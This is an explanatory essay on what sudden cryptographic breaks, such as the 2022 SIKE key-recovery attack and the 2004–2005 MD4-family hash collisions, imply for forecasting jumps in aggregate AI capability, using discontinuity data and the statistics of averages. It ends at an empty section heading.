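# What a sudden break of one cryptographic problem says about AI capability as a whole

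## Background: single breaks, averages over many tasks, and how they are compared

Cryptography is the study of methods for keeping information secret and for proving where it came from. A cryptographic scheme is a set of exact procedures for doing one of these things. In an encryption scheme, one procedure uses a number called a key to turn a readable message into ciphertext, and another turns it back. Sender and recipient may share a single secret key (symmetric encryption), or the recipient may publish one key for encrypting and keep a private one for decrypting (public-key encryption). RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977, is the best-known public-key scheme. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, RSA's security depends on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy but finding them from their product is very hard.

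The description "very hard" is based on experience. Nobody has proved that factoring a large number must take a long time, and the same goes for the problems behind nearly every scheme in use. People trust these schemes because many able attackers have tried and failed to break them. Somebody could still succeed, and the Open University warns in its teaching material that new mathematical tools may substantially weaken algorithms that people had thought immune.

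Cryptanalysis is the search for such weaknesses. Its attacks are compared with brute force, which means trying every possible key until one yields a sensible message. The usual unit of measurement is the bit, which the US standards agency NIST uses to define *security strength*. A scheme has N bits of security if an attacker needs about 2^N operations to defeat it. This figure reflects the best known attack, and each bit lost halves the work required. A fall from 128 bits to 118 therefore reduces the work by a factor of about a thousand, but 2^118 operations are still far beyond any computer.

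Cryptographers use the word "break" loosely. For Schneier, in *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis* (2000), a cipher is broken once someone finds a weakness exploitable with less work than brute force, whether or not the attack is practical. By that standard AES-128, the 128-bit version of the most widely used symmetric cipher, fell in 2011 to an attack of about 2^126.1 operations, which saves the attacker a factor of roughly four. Nobody would call that a sudden advance. For a comparison with AI the bar has to be higher, and a break will mean an attack that solves a cryptographic problem at far lower cost than its designers claimed. The cipher Nimbus is a clean example. Its author believed that no attack would beat a search through all 2^128 keys. Differential cryptanalysis, a technique that follows how differences between two inputs travel through a cipher, recovered the key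 with 256 chosen messages and about 2^10 units of work. Some 118 bits of claimed security went in one paper. (The cipher was less than a year old at the time, so few people had leaned on it.)

A break in this sense is a flaw in the mathematics, not in the software that implements it. The AI company Anthropic makes the same distinction in its account of its own models' work on cryptography, where it explains that a programmer's mistake in a software library can expose encrypted data even when the underlying algorithm is sound. A patch to the library can fix that mistake, but a flaw in the algorithm affects every correct implementation of it.

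AI capability has no unit like the bit. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions or tasks that each cover a small part of what a system can do. Aggregate capability is a single measure of performance across many different tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index is one attempt to measure it, placing models on one scale using their results on many benchmarks. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* grants that extending a steady trend line by a year or two often works, but says that the line does not show what people usually want to know, which is what happens in the world when it reaches a given height.

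### The search for sudden jumps

Whether AI will advance smoothly or in steps matters for planning. A large step could give one developer a decisive lead, or leave no time to test a safeguard on a slightly weaker system first. Because there is no direct evidence about the future, people look at other technologies. Broken ciphers come up because they are stark cases, in which a new idea alone can turn a problem that was out of reach one day into one that takes little computation the next.

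The most systematic collection of past steps comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies long-run questions about AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would predict, and measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new device now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. The group calls anything from ten to a hundred years moderate and anything above a hundred large. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure from it unmistakable, which is a researcher's judgement.

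Grace (2020) summarized results for 37 technological trends (the project's own page counts 38) and reported ten events that produced robust discontinuities of more than 100 years of progress, and five more that produced robust discontinuities of ten to 100 years. Another 48 events departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but those trends were too irregular for the departures to mean much. The ten largest cases include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the first nuclear weapons, and a ceramic that in 1987 raised the highest known superconducting temperature by 140 years' worth of progress.

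AI Impacts meant these counts as a baseline, to be adjusted for whatever is special about AI. At best they give a loose upper bound on how often technology in general jumps, because the sample leans heavily towards jumps. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group gathered about ninety suggestions of developments that might have been abrupt, then looked for data on some of them. The size of a jump also depends on the curve drawn through the earlier points. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

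The choice of what to measure matters at least as much. Nuclear weapons were some seven thousand years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in cost per unit of explosive power, though the evidence was weak. The collection includes two AI trends. The rating of the best chess program showed no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018, and neither did the error rate in the ImageNet image-labelling contest when AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep-learning boom, won it in 2012. The ImageNet trend covers only two earlier years of competition, which is very little to extrapolate from.

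This method does not suit cryptographic breaks well. If the work needed for the best attack on a scheme had been falling by half a bit a year, and a paper then cut it by 26 bits one year after the last improvement, the discontinuity would be 51 years. But often the best attack has not improved since the scheme appeared, so the old rate is zero and the number of years is infinite or meaningless. AI Impacts sets aside points with fewer than two predecessors for a similar reason. For most breaks, the drop in bits is the better number to quote, and "years of progress" is best kept for quantities that were already changing.

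AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* discusses the most direct argument for carrying this over to AI (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across the board). If intelligence is conceptually simple, a few insights, perhaps only one, might be enough for it, and the last insight would bring a huge gain. A cipher broken by one idea would be a small-scale example. AI Impacts answered that society has invented many simple things before, yet discontinuities are rare. The group had verified about five discontinuities when it wrote that answer, and the answer is weaker now. After the full count, Grace wrote that large discontinuities were more common than she had thought, and that on average 14% of the progress in a trend came from large robust ones. That percentage roughly measures lumpiness, the degree to which total progress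 comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones.

### What averaging removes

A more basic objection to using a broken cipher as evidence is that a break changes how hard one problem is to solve. Aggregate capability is an average over many tasks, so a jump on one may hardly affect it.

AI Impacts assumed something like this when it chose its metrics. In a footnote to its page on AGI, it expected miles per dollar to be jumpier for one brand of scooter than for scooters generally, and jumpier for scooters than for all transport. The collected trends lend the idea some support. Grace found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend for features of individual products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, against 0.7 for everything else, a group that includes total book production and deaths from syphilis. She also listed observations against it, including that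 trends in basic physics were not especially jumpy, although one might expect them to have few moving parts and large jumps.

Some broad measures also jumped even though nothing underlying them did. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years before 1919, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles. Once one could, the record speed rose about fourfold in a single flight. A speed record reflects only the best available method, so its trend can change abruptly when one method overtakes another. An average over many tasks behaves differently, and there is an exact result for averages.

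Take N tasks, and let each of them gain some amount over a year. Suppose the gains all have the same variance s², so that s, the standard deviation, is the typical size of a departure from the expected gain. Suppose also that the gains on any two tasks have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the sum is N terms of s² plus N(N − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of different tasks. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

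s²[r + (1 − r)/N]

The second term shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The first does not depend on N at all. With 100 unrelated tasks the average has a standard deviation of 0.1s, so surprises in the average are a tenth the size of surprises on a single task. With a correlation of 0.25 it is about 0.51s. In units of s, the standard deviation of the average comes to:

| Correlation between tasks | 10 tasks | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
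|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

When gains on different tasks share even a modest correlation, adding tasks beyond the first hundred barely reduces the variance of the average gain. With 100 tasks, a correlation of just 0.01 roughly doubles that variance compared with uncorrelated gains.

Each task's gain can be split into a part shared by all the tasks and a part specific to that task. The shared part is a common factor, one underlying quantity that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tasks. Averaging cancels out the task-specific parts and leaves the common factor unchanged. A correlation of 0.25 corresponds to a shared part with standard deviation 0.5s, so the figures in the bottom row settle at 0.5s.

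So the objection holds for independent jumps but fails for correlated ones, where one cause produces sudden gains on many tasks at once. A jump of 60 percentage points on one benchmark out of 100 raises the plain average by only 0.6 points, while the same jump on 40 of them raises it by 24 points. We therefore need to know how many tasks a new idea improves, as well as how much it improves the task that made it famous.

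The correlation r in the formula is between departures from the expected gain, not between scores. Newer models beat older ones on nearly every benchmark, so scores correlate strongly across models even if each benchmark's surprises come at unrelated times. Estimating r from scores would therefore overstate it. The variance describes a typical year well when gains are all of roughly ordinary size, but poorly when most years bring nothing and a rare year brings an enormous gain. Test scores stop at 100%, so one task in 100 can never shift the plain average by more than a point, but improvements in speed and cost have no such ceiling.

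### Three ways to average a speed-up

If one idea makes one of the 100 tasks 2^26 times faster (about 67 million times, or 26 bits) and leaves the other 99 unchanged, how much faster is the whole set?

The arithmetic mean adds the 100 speed-ups and divides by 100, which gives about 671,000. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the hundredth root, which gives 2^0.26, or 1.20. The harmonic mean divides 100 by the sum of their reciprocals, which is just over 99, and gives 1.01. All three are correct averages, but each suits a different practical question.

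The arithmetic mean measures output when each task gets the same amount of time and a unit of output counts the same whatever the task. If each of the 100 tasks gets an hour, the hour spent on the broken cipher yields 67 million units after the breakthrough instead of one, and total output rises 671,000-fold. This average therefore makes one broken cipher look like a huge general advance, even though almost all of the output comes from one task and hardly anybody wants 67 million units of it.

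The geometric mean averages logarithms, so for attacks on ciphers it averages the bits gained. A gain of 26 bits on one task and none on the other 99 averages 0.26 bits per task, or a speedup of about 20%. Every doubling counts equally, whichever task it occurs on and however many doublings came before, which makes the geometric mean a reasonable summary of typical improvement across a varied set of tasks. The 20% figure still overstates the improvement, since someone who needed all 100 results would not finish 20% sooner.

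For that person the right average is the harmonic mean, which measures the time needed to complete a fixed list of jobs. If each of the 100 tasks took an hour, the list used to take 100 hours and now takes 99 hours and about 54 microseconds. Making the one faster task instantaneous would save only those microseconds. The slow tasks are bottlenecks that limit the overall speed however fast the others become. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

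The gap between the three narrows as a gain spreads:

| What becomes faster | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 100, by 2^26 | 671,000 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| 25 tasks in 100, by 2^26 | 16.8 million | 90.5 | 1.33 |
| All 100 tasks, by 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Doubling performance on every task counts as a larger advance than a 67-million-fold gain on a quarter of them under the harmonic mean, but a far smaller one under the other two means. A claim that an advance is large "on average" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which average is meant. Much of the disagreement over single breakthroughs may come from people using different averages without saying so.

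The harmonic mean is the natural starting point when every part of the work has to get done, but it assumes that the list of tasks stays the same. People tend to do more of whatever has become faster. A laboratory that can suddenly run one kind of analysis instantly will redesign its projects to rely on that analysis, and some of the slow steps may drop out. The real gain is then above 1.01, by an amount that depends on how well the fast task can replace the slow ones.

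## The 2022 break of SIKE: one problem falls and the others stand

A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and most other public-key schemes in use today, so in 2016 NIST began a public competition to find replacements. On 5 July 2022 it picked four winners and kept several other candidates for a fourth round of study. One of these was SIKE (Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation), a way for two parties to agree on a secret key over a public channel. SIKE was built on SIDH, a key exchange that David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed in 2011. On 30 July, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) showed how to recover SIKE's private keys in about an hour on a single processor core.

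### What SIKE hid and what it published

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + x, together with a rule for adding two solutions, or points, to get a third. An isogeny is a map from one elliptic curve to another that respects this addition. Each isogeny has a degree, a whole number that measures its size, and when one isogeny follows another the degrees multiply. From each curve that SIKE uses, isogenies of degree 2 lead to three neighbouring curves and isogenies of degree 3 lead to four. These isogenies link the curves into a network far too large for anyone to map.

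The secret is a route through this network. In the smallest version, SIKEp434, Alice takes 216 steps of degree 2 from a public starting curve, and Bob takes 137 steps of degree 3. Each announces the curve where the route ends and keeps the route private. Bob has about 3^137, or 2^217, routes to choose from. The best general attack was to search from both ends until the two searches met, which takes about 2^108 steps, the square root of the number of routes.

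To compute a shared key, each party must repeat their own walk starting from the other's curve. Alice's directions from the original starting curve don't apply to Bob's curve, so Bob also publishes the images of two agreed points under his secret isogeny, and Alice uses these to translate her directions. She publishes two such images for him.

Cryptographers had worried about those extra points for years. *Is SIKE broken yet?*, an online catalogue of isogeny schemes and the attacks on them, traces attacks that exploit the points back to 2017. One later version worked when one party's walk was much longer than the other's, but SIKE's two walks were about equal. Martindale, who would co-write one of the 2022 attacks, published a paper called *How to not break SIDH* in 2019. Despite this attention, the computation needed for the best attack on SIKE as designed had not changed since 2011.

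### How the attack works

Castryck and Decru guess Bob's route one step at a time and test each guess before going on. The test comes from a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani published in 1997 in a paper on counting certain curves.

In a toy example, suppose the part of Bob's route still to be found has three steps, so its degree is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the attacker can construct another isogeny of degree 37 from the same curve. Since 27 + 37 = 64 = 2^6, by Kani's theorem the two maps fit together into one map between two-dimensional objects, which the attacker can compute in six small steps. The two points that Bob published determine those steps. They are the points Alice needs for her steps of degree 2, which is why the sum has to be a power of two. The computation begins at a pair of elliptic curves. It ends at another such pair if the guess was right, and almost certainly at a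 surface that does not split in two if the guess was wrong. To tell the cases apart, the program checks whether one determinant is zero.

Each successful test settles one step of the route for good. Bob's security depended on an attacker having to get all 137 steps right at once, which multiplied the possibilities. When each step can be tested separately, the attacker needs only a few tests per step.

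The attacker still needs the extra isogeny, of degree 37 in the example, and SIKE's designers had made it easy to find by choosing a very simple starting curve, y² = x³ + x. This curve has an additional symmetry, which gives an isogeny of any degree of the form u² + 4v². For degree 37, u = 1 and v = 3.

Onuki's (2022) lecture slides, *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について* ("On the key recovery attack on SIDH"), list the running times from the preprint, except the one for $IKEp182, which Doge Protocol (2022) quoted on NIST's mailing list in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*. The faster times come from *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, which Castryck and Decru (2023) presented at Eurocrypt the following April. The two $IKE entries are small prize challenges that Microsoft set.

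| Parameter set | NIST security level | July 2022 | April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $IKEp182 | none | 4 min | 55 s |
| $IKEp217 | none | 6 min | 85 s |
| SIKEp434 | 1 | 62 min | 10 min |
| SIKEp503 | 2 | 2 h 19 min | 20 min |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | 8 h 15 min | 55 min |
| SIKEp751 | 5 | 20 h 37 min | 3 h 15 min |

The 2022 runs used one core of a 2.6 GHz server processor and broke SIKEp434 in about an hour, or about 2^43 clock cycles. The old attack needs 2^108 steps. Each step takes many cycles, but even counting it as one, SIKEp434 lost about 65 bits of security and SIKEp751 lost about 140. Larger keys were no defence, because going from the smallest parameter set to the largest multiplies the work of the old attack by about 2^79 and the work of the new one by only 20.

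Others could check these results almost at once because Castryck and Decru had released their program. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, offered a live demonstration two days after the preprint, solving Microsoft's $50,000 challenge in under five minutes. Oudompheng and Pope (2022), in *A Note on Reimplementing the Castryck-Decru Attack and Lessons Learned for SageMath*, rewrote the program for SageMath, a different mathematics system. Castryck, in *Efficient key recovery attacks on SIDH*, credits much of the later speed-up to a shortcut that several others found.

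### The repair that failed

The attack relied on the simple starting curve, but replacing it with another publicly generated curve would not have repaired the scheme. Castryck and Decru had already shown in their preprint that any such curve would fail too, because the known ways of generating one also reveal a path back to the original. A repair of this kind therefore needed a starting curve of secret origin. In one older variant of SIDH, Alice picked a random curve before each exchange, partly as a precaution against attacks on the published points.

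This defence did not last long either. Pope (2023), who worked on one of the follow-up papers, recounts the sequence in *Eurocrypt 2023*. A week after the first preprint, Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale published an attack they had found independently, which works from any starting curve. It was slower, with a running time that grows faster than any polynomial in the key length but slower than an exponential. They also showed that one successful test reveals the whole remaining route. Damien Robert then brought the running time back down to a polynomial by moving from two-dimensional objects to eight-dimensional ones. For a key of n bits, *Is SIKE broken yet?* puts the original attack at about n³ operations and Robert's at about n⁸. Robert's attack is slow in practice, but it removed the hope that a better starting curve would rescue the design. The SIKE team now states on its website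 that SIKE and SIDH are insecure and that nobody should use them.

### Which schemes fell with it

Castryck and Decru say their attack requires the secret isogeny to have a fixed, known degree and the parties to publish the images of points. It therefore applies only to isogeny schemes that meet both conditions.

| Scheme | Use | What an attacker sees | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIDH, SIKE | Key exchange | Degree and point images | Broken |
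| B-SIDH | More compact key exchange | Degree and point images | Same method applies |
| SIDH with a random starting curve | Key exchange | Degree and point images | Broken by Robert's attack |
| M-SIDH, MD-SIDH | Repaired key exchange | Point images or degree disguised | Attack does not apply |
| CSIDH | Key exchange | End curve only | Attack does not apply |
| SQISign | Digital signature | No such point images | Attack does not apply |

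CSIDH survived because its walks give the same result in either order. Pope explains that Alice and Bob can each repeat their own walk from the other's curve, so neither has to send translated directions. According to Onuki, the 2022 break solved the problem of finding an isogeny between two curves when the attacker also receives the images of points, but finding one from the curves alone is as hard as it was before.

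CSIDH has an older weakness against quantum computers, and a separate attack by Dartois and De Feo broke the proposed parameters of another isogeny scheme, OSIDH. So a scheme that survived the SIKE attack is not necessarily safe. But even among SIKE's closest relatives, the attack applied to exactly those schemes that shared one specific ingredient.

Castryck and Decru broke SIKE with a general method for reconstructing an isogeny from its effect on a few points, and the same method can be used to build cryptographic schemes. By Pope's account, all three speakers on the attacks at Eurocrypt said they expected constructive applications. Such designs appeared in 2023. In one of them, the encryption scheme FESTA, the holder of the private key decrypts a message by running a version of the attack.

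### SIKE in a count of candidates

The attack on SIKE did not affect the candidates from other branches of mathematics, because none of them involves isogenies. *Breaking SIKE* (2023), a set of lecture slides, lists NIST's 2022 choices as Kyber, Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+. The first three use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and rely on the difficulty of finding a grid point close to the origin or to another given position. SPHINCS+ relies only on hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Code-based candidates such as Classic McEliece rely on the difficulty of correcting errors in a scrambled message.

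*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) collects the losing entries from four NIST competitions to test whether language models can find attacks. Practical attacks exist on 47 of these 183 candidates. Of the 63 post-quantum entries, 18 are practically broken, including SIKE. The break of SIKE was one of the most dramatic in recent cryptography, but without it the share of practically broken post-quantum entries would be 27.0% instead of 28.6%.

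These shares are too high because the list leaves out every winner except AES, and a scheme wins only if nobody has broken it. Adding the four schemes chosen in 2022 lowers the post-quantum share to 18 of 67, or 26.9%. The shares also depend on which attacks count as practical. The list includes Rainbow, a signature scheme, among those without a practical attack, although cryptanalysts broke it in 2022 with a weekend of computing on a laptop.

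The result is similar when measured in bits of security. A loss of 65 bits on one of 63 candidates averages to about one bit per candidate, so attacks became about twice as fast by the geometric mean. If all 63 would have taken equally long to break, someone who had to break them all would save less than 2% of the total time.

SIKE does stand out for how late it was broken. NIST had eliminated the other 46 broken candidates in the first or second round, before most of them had received much scrutiny. Breaks after five years in the competition are much rarer than breaks in general, which a simple count of broken candidates doesn't show.

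This count is also a flawed measure of reach. SIKE was the only isogeny scheme in the competition, so the attack could add only one to the count, whatever it did to SIKE's relatives. If NIST had accepted five variants of SIDH, the same paper would have added five. By contrast, the list has many lattice schemes, and they mostly fell separately. HILA5, LOTUS and Round2 are among the broken ones, while FrodoKEM, SABER and NewHope are not. In any average over tasks, the number of tasks that one idea affects depends partly on how many near-copies of a task someone chose to include.

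### A population of single problems

SIKE is only one scheme. The best source for a wider view of progress on individual computational problems is *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021), which covers 113 algorithm families. A family is a set of methods that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. Sherry and Thompson took the families from 57 textbooks in eleven areas of computer science, including cryptography, and traced improvements through more than 1,137 research papers.

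They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it slowed the growth of the worst-case number of operations with input size n, for instance from n² to n log n. They left out approximate methods, quantum algorithms and gains from using several processors. For each algorithm family, they divided the number of operations the first algorithm needs by the number the best one needs, and converted the ratio into a yearly rate. This ignores constant factors, which could matter if faster algorithms had larger ones. Where they could reconstruct the constants (65% of families), ignoring them made almost no difference.

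Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. Most of that 14% had gone from exponential to polynomial time, as also happened with SIKE. The median family improved by 6% a year for problems of size one thousand, 15% for one million and 28% for one billion.

A yearly rate makes these histories look smoother than they were. Sherry and Thompson note that hardware improves steadily while algorithms improve in large, infrequent steps. Between 1977 and 1982, the number of operations needed to find the stretch of a list with the largest sum (the maximum subarray problem) fell from n³ to n² to n log n to n, and it has not fallen since. For a list of one million numbers, that is a trillionfold gain. The Computing Community Consortium (2024) compares this with a gain of about 30,000-fold from hardware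 over thirty years.

The families had 163 improvements in total after their first algorithms, or about two a year since 1940. A typical family therefore goes decades between improvements, even though one occurs somewhere in the collection every several months. An index that recorded only the share of families that improved each year would change fairly gradually.

A break in one family can sharply raise an index of speed. Going from 2^n operations to n³ at a size of one million saves nearly a million bits of work. Spread over 113 families, this is still almost 9,000 bits each, so even the geometric mean jumps. Breaking SIKE moved this average by only one bit because its designers had set the starting difficulty at around 2^108, comfortably out of reach but no further. The harmonic mean changes much less. If 14% of equally long tasks became instantaneous and the rest did not change, the whole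 list would go only 1.16 times as fast.

Sudden advances on single problems are therefore ordinary. But Sherry and Thompson treat each family separately, so their work doesn't show how often one idea improves several. Their dates are weak evidence that gains can cluster. In the 1970s, 34% of the families known by then improved, and that share fell in later decades, but many different ideas could have produced those improvements over ten years. Cryptanalysis has clearer cases of a shared cause, such as the method that broke several hash functions in 2004 and 2005.

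## The 2004 and 2005 hash collisions: one method, many targets

The SIKE attack worked only against the few schemes that published the same extra information. In August 2004, Xiaoyun Wang of Shandong University announced results that applied much more widely, at the Crypto conference's evening session for short informal talks. She and her colleagues had attacked four hash functions, and within six months related work had produced attacks on two more, including SHA-1, then a US federal standard.

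A hash function computes a short, fixed-length hash value from a file, 128 bits long for MD5 and 160 for SHA-1. Digital signature programs sign this value instead of the whole file. A collision is two different files with the same hash value. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible files than hash values, but security depends on nobody being able to find one. Otherwise an attacker could prepare two contracts with the same hash value, ask someone to sign the harmless one, and attach the signature to the other.

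A birthday search finds collisions in any hash function by hashing many files and comparing the results. For a 128-bit function this takes about 2^64 files, because that many files make about 2^127 pairs and each pair matches with probability 2^-128. A hash function with an n-bit output therefore offers at most n/2 bits of security against collisions.

### Steering two messages to the same value

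The method is simplest in MD4, which Ron Rivest designed in 1990. MD4 cuts a message into 512-bit blocks of sixteen 32-bit words and keeps a running state in four 32-bit registers. It processes each block in 48 steps, split into three rounds of 16. Each step mixes one message word into one register, using additions, a simple logical function of the other registers, and a rotation of the bits. Each round uses every word once.

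In *Cryptanalysis of the Hash Functions MD4 and RIPEMD*, Wang, Lai and colleagues first choose a difference between two messages, confined to three of the sixteen message words. They then work out a path, which is the exact difference in the registers after every step. A difference appears early and cancels by step 25, then another appears at step 36 and cancels by step 41. The registers end up equal, so the two messages have the same hash value.

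The path holds only if certain bits in the registers have the right values. In the first round, for example, the logical function takes three bits x, y and z and returns y if x is 1, or z if x is 0. A difference in y disappears when x is 0, so "x must be 0" becomes a condition on the message. Step 9 alone needs ten conditions. A random message meets all the conditions on the path with probability 2^-122, so trying random messages would take far longer than a birthday search.

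Message modification makes the attack practical. Each of the first 16 steps uses a new message word, so the attacker can choose a register value and solve for the word that produces it. This satisfies the first-round conditions and raises the probability of success to 2^-25. Second-round conditions are harder to satisfy because changing a word there also disturbs the first round. For some of them, Wang and her colleagues adjust five consecutive words so that the changes cancel within the first round but still flip the desired bit in the second. This raises the probability to between 2^-6 and 2^-2, and the whole attack takes fewer than 2^8 MD4 computations. As with SIKE, most of the gain comes from dealing with conditions separately.

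### The six functions

The amounts of work below are measured in hash computations, except those for MD5 and the earlier HAVAL-128 attack, which are numbers of attempts inferred from the success probability.

| Function | Birthday search | Best earlier attack on the full function | Attack by Wang and colleagues | Bits gained over the earlier best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD4 | 2^64 | 2^20 (1996) | under 2^8 | 12 |
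| HAVAL-128 | 2^64 | about 2^29 (2003) | practical | – |
| RIPEMD | 2^64 | none | about 2^18 | 46 |
| MD5 | 2^64 | none | about 2^37 | 27 |
| SHA-0 | 2^80 | 2^51 (2004) | under 2^39 | 12 |
| SHA-1 | 2^80 | none | under 2^69 | 11 |

Six functions in six months is a slightly flattering count. Hans Dobbertin had already broken MD4 in 1996, and others had attacked HAVAL-128 the year before. Antoine Joux announced a real collision for SHA-0 at the same 2004 conference, after an independent search that used about 80,000 hours of processor time. That leaves RIPEMD, MD5 and SHA-1 as functions whose full versions had no earlier collision attack. (For MD5, researchers had found collisions only by tampering with the fixed starting values of the registers.)

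SHA-1 also lost much less security than the others. The attack cut the work of finding a collision by eleven bits, a factor of about 2,000, but the remaining 2^69 operations were still out of reach for nearly everyone. Kaminsky (2005), in *SHA-1 cracked*, pointed out that anyone with that much computing power could have found MD5 collisions by brute force, and told readers not to expect a real SHA-1 collision soon; the first one came in 2017.

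The method also had to change between MD5 and SHA-0. Wang, Yu and Yin explain in *Efficient Collision Search Attacks on SHA-0* that the conditions left over after the first round of MD5 cluster in steps 17 and 18, where modifying the message can satisfy them, but in SHA-0 they are spread out. SHA-0 runs for 80 steps, and an attack on it combines "local collisions", six-step patterns in which a difference enters and then cancels. The starting points of these patterns must follow the rule by which SHA-0 expands 16 message words into 80, which leaves 65,536 candidate arrangements.

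Earlier attackers had imposed three further restrictions that seemed necessary, which left only three possible arrangements of local collisions. The one they used had 27 local collisions from step 17 onwards. Wang, Yu and Yin dropped two of the restrictions and found about 30 arrangements with only 17 to 19 local collisions from step 21 onwards, which left fewer conditions to satisfy by luck. However, dropping the restrictions led to a path through the first round that looked impossible, and the three researchers spent most of their effort repairing it by hand.

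The same idea worked against SHA-1. In *Finding Collisions in the Full SHA-1*, Wang, Yin and Yu (2005) estimated that an arrangement needed fewer than 27 local collisions after the first round to be faster than the birthday search. They reduced the number to 25 by dropping all three conditions. They could not run the full attack, so they tested their techniques on a 58-step version of SHA-1 and found a real collision in about 2^33 operations.

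So "one method" means a core of shared techniques plus several months of skilled work on each harder target. Joux and Peyrin's *Hash Functions and the (Amplified) Boomerang Attack* describes the 2004 attacks as a combination of differential cryptanalysis, which was already long familiar from ciphers, and newer tools such as message modification.

### What the targets shared

All six functions descend from MD4. They process a message in short steps using the same kinds of simple operation, so a technique for steering differences through one of them was useful against the rest. Hash functions built from block ciphers work differently, and the attacks did not affect them.

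But SHA-256, the most widely used member of the SHA-2 family, survived, even though Wang and colleagues list it among MD4's descendants too. The difference seems to lie mainly in how each function prepares the message. MD4 reuses the sixteen words of each message block unchanged. SHA-0 mixes them into 80 words, and SHA-1 does the same but rotates each new word by one bit. That rotation is the only difference between the two functions, but the attack on SHA-0 takes 2^39 operations and the one on SHA-1 takes 2^69. SHA-256 uses a more complicated expansion, and later researchers found that its properties prevent the 2004 techniques from being extended efficiently.

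Progress on SHA-2 has been gradual instead. Cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer steps, and for SHA-256, which has 64, they went from 18 steps to 24 and then, in 2013, to 31. *New Records in Collision Attacks on SHA-2* (Li, Liu and Wang, 2024) describes almost no progress after 2015. *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) then reached 37 steps by automating the search for local collisions, which people had previously constructed by hand. A few months later, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) reached 38 steps with an attack that takes 2^104.3 operations, against 2^128 for a birthday search. The same method also gave a 38-step attack on SHA-512, whose full version has 80 steps. A better search tool thus improved attacks on two closely related functions at once, though neither function is close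 to being broken.

The hash attacks suggest that one idea can produce many breaks when the targets share the feature it exploits. Two other episodes in cryptography help test this.

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman proposed a public-key scheme based on the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers from a list add up to a given total. This is easy if each number exceeds the sum of those before it. If the list is 2, 3, 7 and 14, a total of 16 must include 14, which leaves 2. The owner of the key disguises such a list by multiplying each number by a secret factor and keeping the remainder after division by a secret modulus. With factor 10 and modulus 27, the list becomes 20, 3, 16 and 5, and the same choice, now 20 and 5, adds up to 25. Outsiders see only the disguised list, but the owner can undo the multiplication.

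The LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982 for factoring polynomials, finds fairly short vectors in a lattice. An attacker can use the public numbers and the total to build a lattice in which the correct choice of numbers is an unusually short vector. Adi Shamir broke the basic scheme in 1982 with a related method, and over the next few years others used LLL to break most of its variants. The attack works well when the numbers are long compared with how many there are, because few other choices then produce the same total. The Chor–Rivest scheme used shorter numbers relative to their count and remained unbroken until 1998, when Serge Vaudenay broke its proposed parameters with a different method. Here too, vulnerability depended on a specific feature of each scheme, which the name "knapsack" only roughly indicated.

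Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, is a harder test because its targets look less alike. One target, RSA, depends on factoring, and the algorithm factors a number by finding a period. For example, dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeats, so the period is 4. Half of that is 2, and 7² is 49. The numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5, respectively, with 15. For a large number, no known ordinary algorithm finds the period quickly, but a large quantum computer could.

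Diffie–Hellman key exchange hides a secret exponent s in a public number h = g^s. The product g^x · h^y stays the same if x rises by s and y falls by 1, so s is again a hidden period, this time in two dimensions. Elliptic-curve schemes have the same structure but add points instead of multiplying numbers. A single machine that could find such periods at scale would break all three kinds of scheme.

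Before 1994 a cryptographer could reasonably have treated factoring and elliptic curves as independent risks. The best factoring algorithm for ordinary computers is not comparably effective against well-chosen elliptic curves, which is why elliptic-curve keys can be much shorter than RSA keys. Whether two problems are variants of one problem therefore depends on the method of attack, and people may not see the connection until someone finds that method. This makes correlated jumps hard to predict, even from a carefully sorted list of tasks.

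### Counting independent problems

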